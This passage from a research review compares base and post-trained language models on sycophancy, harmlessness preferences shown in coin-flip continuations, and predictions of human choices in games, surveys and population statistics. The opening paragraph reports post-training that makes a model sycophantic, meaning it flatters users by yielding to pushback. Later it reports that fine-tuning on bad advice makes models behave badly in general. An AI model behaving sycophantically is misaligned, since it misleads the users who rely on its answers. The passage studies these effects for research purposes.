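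They also tried to use activations to find the training examples responsible for the sycophancy. They measured how DPO had changed the model's activations on the test questions, then removed the training pairs whose preferred and rejected responses differed in the same direction. Removing 60,000 pairs didn't reduce the sycophancy. When the method's developers filtered out 30,000 pairs, another unwanted behaviour fell by 63%, so the sycophancy here probably comes from small contributions across the whole dataset.

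The largest change in OLMo 2's response to hints came at SFT, whereas Olmo 3's rate under pushback rose sharply at DPO. The results are compatible because the tests, models and preference data all differ. Blank and colleagues measured nothing before SFT, so they can't say how much of the initial 12% came from that stage.

### A user's coin flip

The second comparison of base and post-trained models tests for a preference where there is no correct answer. Anthropic introduced the test in February 2026. A user's message says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model should do, one harmless and one harmful, and breaks off at "it came up". The model predicts the user's next word, and nothing in the message makes heads or tails more likely. In one example, heads meant solving a problem about dice and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with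 "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, by Jord Nguyen, repeats the test on open models. Nguyen paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and wrote each pair in four ways, varying which task came first and whether heads or tails stood for the harmful one. This gives 400 messages. For each, Nguyen rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to add up to 1, then calculated

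bias = average of [*p*(harmless outcome) − *p*(harmful outcome)]

Averaging over the four versions cancels preferences unrelated to harm. For example, a model that always gives heads a 70% probability scores +0.4 when heads stands for the harmless task and −0.4 when tails does, so its bias is 0. A bias of 0.4 means that the model gives the harmless outcome an average probability of 70%.

Base models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families showed almost no bias, apart from a mild lean in the largest Qwen model. Most post-trained versions favoured the harmless outcome, with scores from 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 14B. Nguyen reports that the bias grows with size within each family, apart from a slightly negative result for Gemma 3 4B. In one set of results, however, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 0.58, below the 14B model.

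The task here is to continue a text, which is what base models learn to do. Misleadingly low flip counts are therefore much less of a concern than with exam questions, which a base model may not answer. The words for heads and tails typically held about 90% of the probability, and averaged at least 56% for every model.

### Where the lean appears in Olmo's training

The jump at DPO in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct showed up in this test, where the bias rose from about 0.10 after SFT to 0.40 after DPO. The Think version had no such jump. Nguyen attributes the difference between the versions to their preference pairs, because ranking chat replies, unlike ranking reasoning, also ranks how an assistant behaves.

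The data in *Olmo 3* complicate Nguyen's explanation. Both preference sets contain everyday chat prompts, with 40,701 from the largest chat source in the Think set and 30,248 in the Instruct set. Safety prompts make up 5.9% of the Think set and 10.3% of the Instruct set. Both sets include responses from the same two Qwen3 models. But the Think responses include long written reasoning, which may account for much of the contrast between them, and the Instruct set adds pairs judged by GPT and multi-turn conversations. Nguyen's explanation remains plausible, but the two sets differ in too many ways to confirm it.

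Safer replies alone don't explain the lean either. The Instruct model already scored 92.1 on Olmo's safety tests after SFT, before the lean appeared, and 88.9 after DPO. The Think model scored about 65 at both stages, so weaker safety training might help explain why it never developed the lean.

Measured with the logit lens, the base model's lean towards the harmless task reaches 0.31 about nine tenths of the way through the layers, and the last layers reduce it to 0.10. SFT removes most of this internal lean but hardly changes the output. After DPO, the lean peaks at about 0.60 inside the model and is 0.40 at the output. DPO may therefore have rebuilt a preference that the base model already had in some form. This interpretation assumes that the logit lens is accurate in intermediate layers, whose activations the model never turns directly into words.

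### Choices between two tasks

Nguyen also asked six post-trained models directly which task they would prefer, A or B, and read the probabilities of the two letters. The models gave the harmless task the higher probability in all 1,200 cases, so Nguyen compared the log-odds in its favor, averaged over both orders of the tasks. Pairs with higher log-odds for the harmless task tended to show a larger coin-flip bias. The correlation was positive in all six models and was 0.46 over all pairs.

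This fits the idea that the preference an assistant shows in its replies also affects its predictions of what the user will say. But a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and a third factor could produce it. For example, a more shocking harmful task might make both the letter and the coin-flip outcome less likely, without either affecting the other.

As a stronger test, Nguyen measured the bias in models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which is known to make models behave badly in general. The user messages in the training data were all ordinary requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias fell from 0.08 to −0.14 with the sports data and to −0.17 with the financial data. In Qwen 2.5 14B, it fell from about 0.62 to 0.11 with either dataset. Training a model only on its replies can therefore change what it predicts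 for the user.

Anthropic lists several possible explanations for the original result. The network as a whole may have acquired the assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the assistant would like, or the assistant's traits may carry over to other characters the network writes. Nguyen's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction for direct choices between tasks, with a much larger effect than the directions for hints. They had the post-trained Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose repeatedly between two tasks in random order, then converted the choices into a score for each of 6,000 tasks, much as a reward model turns comparisons into rewards. A direction fitted to the activations predicted the scores of new tasks with correlations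 of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A separate model that only encodes the task's text predicted the scores less well, so the direction captures more than the topic.

The team then steered Gemma by adding the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. Gemma had about a 99% chance of choosing the first task, which fell to about 1% when the team reversed the signs. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. Differences in method may explain part of the contrast with the 7% to 20% recovered for hints. Gilg and colleagues pushed the two options apart directly, while Gupta and colleagues changed only the last token and had to restore one correct letter among several.

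The direction also follows changes in preference. Under the default assistant, harmless replies scored 4.5 points higher than harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful replies scored 1.2 points higher, although the team had fitted the direction only to the default assistant's choices. Scores from the text-only comparison model did not reverse. Gilg and colleagues didn't examine base models or intermediate checkpoints, so it is unknown whether this direction exists after pretraining or first appears later, as the coin-flip lean does in Olmo.

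## Comparisons with recorded human choices

To test how well a model predicts human choices, researchers compare its probabilities with choices people have made. If 70% of people accepted an offer, the model should ideally give accepting a probability of 70%, whether or not accepting was wise. In repeated games, base models predict people's choices better than their post-trained versions do. For lotteries, opinion surveys and population statistics, which version predicts better depends on the models and on how researchers score the predictions.

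### Ten thousand decisions in repeated games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. It measured how well each model predicted 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game.

| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Comparisons won, base / post-trained |
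|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a proposed split of some money | 1,788 | 75 / 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who may be lying about quality | 3,180 | 32 / 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, refuse it or deal with someone else | 1,182 | 25 / 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | Which of two moves to make, over ten rounds | 3,900 | 81 / 13 |

The two matrix games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, and the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to coordinate but disagree about which option to coordinate on. In every game, people played against language models. The matrix players knew their opponent might be a model, while the others saw only an opponent with a name such as Alice.

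For each decision, the model received the rules, the history of the game and the start of a structured reply that stopped where the decision would go. The researchers read the next-token probabilities of the permitted decisions and rescaled them to add up to 1. They calculated the correlation between the predicted probability of a "yes" and the actual decisions, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and counted the model with the higher correlation as the better predictor.

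The 120 model pairs and four games gave 480 possible comparisons, of which 235 passed two filters. The first required both models to give the permitted decisions at least 80% of the probability on average, to keep the rescaled figures meaningful. The second removed pairs in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. Base models won 213 of the remaining comparisons and lost 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The filters raise this ratio, but base models still won clearly with only the first filter (284 to 50) and with no filters (380 to 100).

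Prompt format explains at most part of the base models' lead. In the main comparison, base models received plain text and post-trained models received their chat template. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the template. They also won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt asked what a participant had decided, which suggests that post-trained models didn't lose just because they were choosing for themselves instead of predicting someone else.

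The 120 pairs are not independent, because 32 of them come from the Qwen family and some models appear in more than one pair. The published p-values, some below 10⁻⁴⁰, are therefore too small. Even so, base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, with margins ranging from 5–3 for SmolLM to 17–0 for Llama.

### First rounds, one-shot games and lotteries

Base models lose their lead in the first round, when there is no history to use. In bargaining, post-trained models won the first round 61 to 32, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onward. Post-trained models also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), but those margins could be due to chance.

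Shapira and colleagues then tested two sets of single decisions. The first has about 93,000 decisions from 2,416 matrix games that people played only once. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on this set and led in all 12 types of game. The second has 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) against an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). Post-trained models won 62 of 90 comparisons on this set.

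The one-shot result is hard to reconcile with the correlations published for individual models, which all lie between −0.13 and 0.16. None of the models predicted people's choices well, and the 0.3 filter from the repeated games would have removed every pair. The wins and the correlations may have been calculated differently, but until someone explains the difference, the 4.1 to 1 ratio is weak evidence.

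The lottery correlations are much higher, but the effect of post-training differs between model families. Before filtering, the base model had the higher correlation in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs and the post-trained model in eight. For Qwen2 72B, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.72 after post-training. The post-trained models' overall lead therefore comes from other families, where some base models could barely do the task. Gemma 7B, for example, rose from 0.12 to 0.61. Qwen's base models, some pretrained partly on instruction data, may already be able to answer such questions. In other families, part of the gain may come from learning the question format rather than learning more about how people handle risk.

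### Approved behaviour and narrower probabilities

Shapira and colleagues attribute the results to what preference training rewards. Raters approve of replies that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so a model trained on their judgements learns how people ought to behave. This should make its answers match human choices better in simple decisions, where people often do what theory recommends, but worse in repeated games, where people bluff, retaliate and respond to how the other player has treated them.

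This explanation combines two standards that can conflict, game theory's and the raters'. The paper cites one-shot games as evidence that post-trained models follow norms, because these models' predictions are closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. But in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, and raters who reward cooperation would presumably favour the opposite. Being closer to equilibrium suggests that a model has learned textbook game theory, which could come from SFT on worked solutions as easily as from raters' approval. The study compares only the first and last stages of training, so it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

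The paper also points to preference collapse, in which probability concentrates on the favoured reply. Whether this could produce these results depends on how narrow distributions affect correlation. Suppose four situations are equally common, and people accept offers in them 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. The table compares three invented models. Log loss is the cross-entropy loss used in SFT, applied here to people's actual decisions.

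| Predicted acceptance in the four situations | Correlation with decisions | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.0001%, 1.7%, 98.3%, 99.9999% | 0.40 | 2.21 |
| 49.4%, 49.8%, 50.2%, 50.6% | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The second model multiplies the first one's log-odds by ten, as preference training with a β of 0.1 might. Its log loss is far worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time, but its correlation barely falls. The third model hardly distinguishes the situations, yet its correlation is perfect in this example because correlation ignores the level and scale of the predictions. Narrowing therefore lowers the correlation only slightly if the model still ranks the situations correctly. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the base models' probabilities were accurate. The 0.45 in the first row is the best score possible here, since individual decisions vary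 even when the acceptance rate is known. The highest correlation in the real repeated games, about 0.5, may therefore be better than it looks.

Narrowing would lower the correlation more if it made a model give almost the same answer in every situation, because the small remaining differences might be unrelated to what people did. This could explain why many post-trained models have correlations near zero, but not why some have strongly negative ones. In bargaining, Llama 3 70B's correlation fell from 0.35 before post-training to −0.36 after it, so the post-trained model tended to give a higher probability of acceptance to offers that people refused.

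A change in what the model favours could produce such a reversal. If the reward for accepting is highest in situations where people tend to refuse, perhaps because refusing looks spiteful or wasteful, a small β would amplify that difference until it outweighed the base model's prediction. This would fit the idea that preference training favours behaviour people approve of. But Shapira and colleagues didn't compare the bargaining predictions with any standard of fair or rational play, so the idea is untested in bargaining, where the reversals are clearest.

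Base models may also have an advantage for a simpler reason, which is that people often repeat their earlier choices. The history of a persuasion or matrix game includes those choices, and a base model tends to continue such patterns, so it could predict a habitual buyer or defector without representing trust or retaliation. Post-training may weaken that tendency. This would also explain why base models lead only after the first round. Hiding the person's own earlier choices while leaving the opponent's moves visible would test this explanation. The study included a prompt without the dialogue history, but too few pairs passed the filters for a useful comparison.

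### Whose opinions a model reflects

Surveys allow a more direct test of narrowing because they show how a whole population divided on each question. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 demographic groups, on 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. It uses the probabilities the models assign to the option letters.

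Survey options usually have an order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so choosing a neighbouring option is a smaller error than choosing the opposite one. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It is the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other, counting each share of probability times the number of steps it moves. For *N* options, the score is

match = 1 − distance / (*N* − 1)

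Suppose people's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four options. If a model always gives the first answer, 30% of the probability has to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. The distance is 1 and the score is 0.67.

| Model's probabilities | Score |
|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% (same as people) | 1.00 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.83 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.67 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.67 |

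On this measure, a model that always gives the most popular answer scores no better than one that reverses the public's views, and a model that spreads its answers evenly across the options scores higher than both. Unlike correlation, the measure heavily penalises a model for concentrating its answers on fewer options than the public does, and it gives a fairly high score to a model with no information about public opinion.

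The next table gives scores for two OpenAI base models, ada and davinci, and for text-davinci-003, which had been trained on human feedback.

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

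Santurkar and colleagues conclude that human feedback shifted OpenAI's models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The shift is relative, because the post-trained model matches liberals better than it matches conservatives but less well than the base model davinci did. Post-training doesn't always have this effect, since AI21's post-trained model behaves much like a base model.

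Much of the overall drop comes from the model concentrating its probability on a single option. text-davinci-003 typically gave one option more than 99% of the probability, even on divisive subjects such as guns. To test whether its answers matched some group's most common views, the researchers sharpened each group's distribution with temperature scaling and compared it with the model's. The model came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rate of 99%, which no real group of Democrats would. Comparing only the most popular answers would have made the model seem highly representative of Democrats.

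The groups that OpenAI's post-trained models matched best resemble the contractors described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and had degrees. This suggests that raters may have shifted the models' answers toward those groups, but OpenAI hasn't published who rated replies for its later models. The instruction data or the company's guidelines could also have caused the shift.

The base models' high scores need as much caution. The small model ada scored higher than davinci for every ideological and income group, though it is unlikely to know more about public opinion. Its probabilities may have been spread more evenly across the answer options. On average, all 60 groups matched the general public better than any of the nine models did.

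### Training on survey answers

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between each model's answers and those of 22 American groups on 500 contentious questions. As reference points for judging base models, they reported a distance of 0.178 for an even spread over the options and 0.031 for a new random sample of the same people. The table shows four base models, first with only a description of the group in the prompt and then after fine-tuning on other surveys.

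| Base model | Prompt only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B matched human choices barely better than an even spread across the options would. It also failed to adapt its answers to the education level named in the prompt. Llama 3 70B did better, so larger base models seem to contain some information about how opinions are distributed.

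There is much less evidence on post-training here. Suh and colleagues compared one pair of models, Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The chat version predicted opinions less well because it put most of its probability on one letter, such as A, regardless of people's opinions. Shapira and colleagues cite this result as showing that post-trained models are dramatically worse at predicting opinions, but one pair is weak support for such a general claim. The preference for one letter may also be selection bias rather than a narrow opinion. Fine-tuning on survey data spread out the chat version's answers, but the chat version still did clearly worse than the fine-tuned base model on questions from a different survey organisation.

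The fine-tuning works because it trains the model on the share of each group that chose each option, rather than on single answers. When the team instead trained Llama 2 7B to give only the most popular answer, that version did worst of all those they tried. Modular Pluralism combines several models trained on text from different communities. It identified the most popular answer more often than prompting did, cutting errors from 72.7% to 55.6%, but it represented the population as a whole worse than an even spread across the options would, with a distance of 0.285 from the full distribution.

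### Reactions to question wording

People's survey answers also change with the wording, in ways survey researchers have documented for decades. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether nine models react the same way. They wrote pairs of survey questions for five known effects, including the tendencies to agree with a statement, to choose options near the top of a list, and to answer differently when a question says "forbid" instead of "not allow". They also added typos and scrambled letters, which don't normally affect people's answers. They sampled 50 answers to each version of each question.

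No model reacted like people in all five tests, and every model reacted to some of the typos. Llama 2 70B, a base model, came closest. The Llama 2 chat models generally reacted less than the base models to the changes that affect people, especially changes in wording. The exception was removing the middle option from a scale, which affected the chat models more. They also reacted more to typos. In the 29 cases where typos significantly affected both versions of a model, the chat version's answers changed more in 23, and its changes were 81% larger on average.

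Narrower distributions could contribute to both patterns. If a model gives one option 99% of the probability, a small shift in the probabilities often leaves its sampled answers unchanged, but a shift that changes its top option changes nearly all 50 answers. Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the differences to RLHF, partly because a version of Llama 2 70B with only instruction tuning showed no clear effect. Another developer trained that version on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. They also took the human effects from earlier studies instead of giving people the same questions, so they can compare the direction of an effect but not its size.

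A model that reproduces human opinions doesn't necessarily reproduce human reactions to wording. Two versions of GPT-3.5 matched Pew's respondents almost equally well, but modifying the questions affected their answers very differently. This matters to researchers who want to test a questionnaire on a model before giving it to people, because they often want to learn how the wording affects answers.

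### Population statistics, where tuned models do better

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, found the opposite effect of post-training on factual questions about topics such as diabetes, drug use and home ownership. They compared models' estimates with American statistics from ten sources, using two prompt formats. The first asks whether a person with certain characteristics has, say, ever used marijuana, and they took the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as its estimate for that group. The second asks for the probability directly and offers 22 answers, from 0% through five-point ranges to 100%.

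One study compared the base and post-trained versions of five models on 94 tasks that combine two to five characteristics, such as age, sex and income. In all five pairs, the post-trained version did at least as well as the base version overall, although it did worse on some tasks. The paper's main text describes the effect of tuning as small, and all the scores were poor.

The scoring may explain part of the contrast with opinion surveys. A score of 100 means that sampling error could account for any difference from the real statistics. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the better of two baselines, an even spread or answering the same way for everyone. A base model that spreads its probability evenly therefore gets 0, while its Wasserstein score would be generous. A post-trained model that is confidently wrong on one task also gets 0 rather than a lower score, so its successes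 on other tasks can still raise its average. The subject matters too, since these questions have published answers that a model can learn as facts.

Even the better scores don't show detailed knowledge of the population. On a subset of 63 tasks, giving every group the national average would have scored 46, and no model, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did clearly better. Plečko and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 2,500 short stories about invented individuals whose characteristics followed the real statistics. Some scores rose, but others fell to zero. Suh and colleagues had trained on the shares themselves, which seems to teach a distribution far more effectively than a few thousand individual examples.

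### A good prediction and a good answer

Comparisons with human choices measure how closely a model's probabilities match the choices of a particular group of people in a particular setting. This is the right test for researchers who want to simulate voters or customers, and for them a post-trained model's narrow range of answers is a serious fault. For an assistant, the test can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, if someone in a bargaining game is about to reject a fair final offer out of anger, leaving both players with nothing, the test favours a model that gives rejection a high probability, even though a good assistant should probably recommend accepting.

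Santurkar and colleagues warn developers against treating their scores for how well a model's opinions match a group's as a target, because a perfect match would include the group's prejudices. A user who asks for advice also gains little from an assistant that picks its opinion at random in proportion to national poll results. However, a model that gives almost every user the same opinion on a divisive subject could influence many people in one direction.

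An assistant could always recommend the same option and still correctly report that 40% of people prefer another. In the harder tests of population statistics, the best post-trained model scored 17 when the researchers estimated the percentages from its answer probabilities, and the best score was 33 when they asked for the percentages directly. Looking only at answer probabilities can therefore underestimate how well a post-trained model can describe differences between people.
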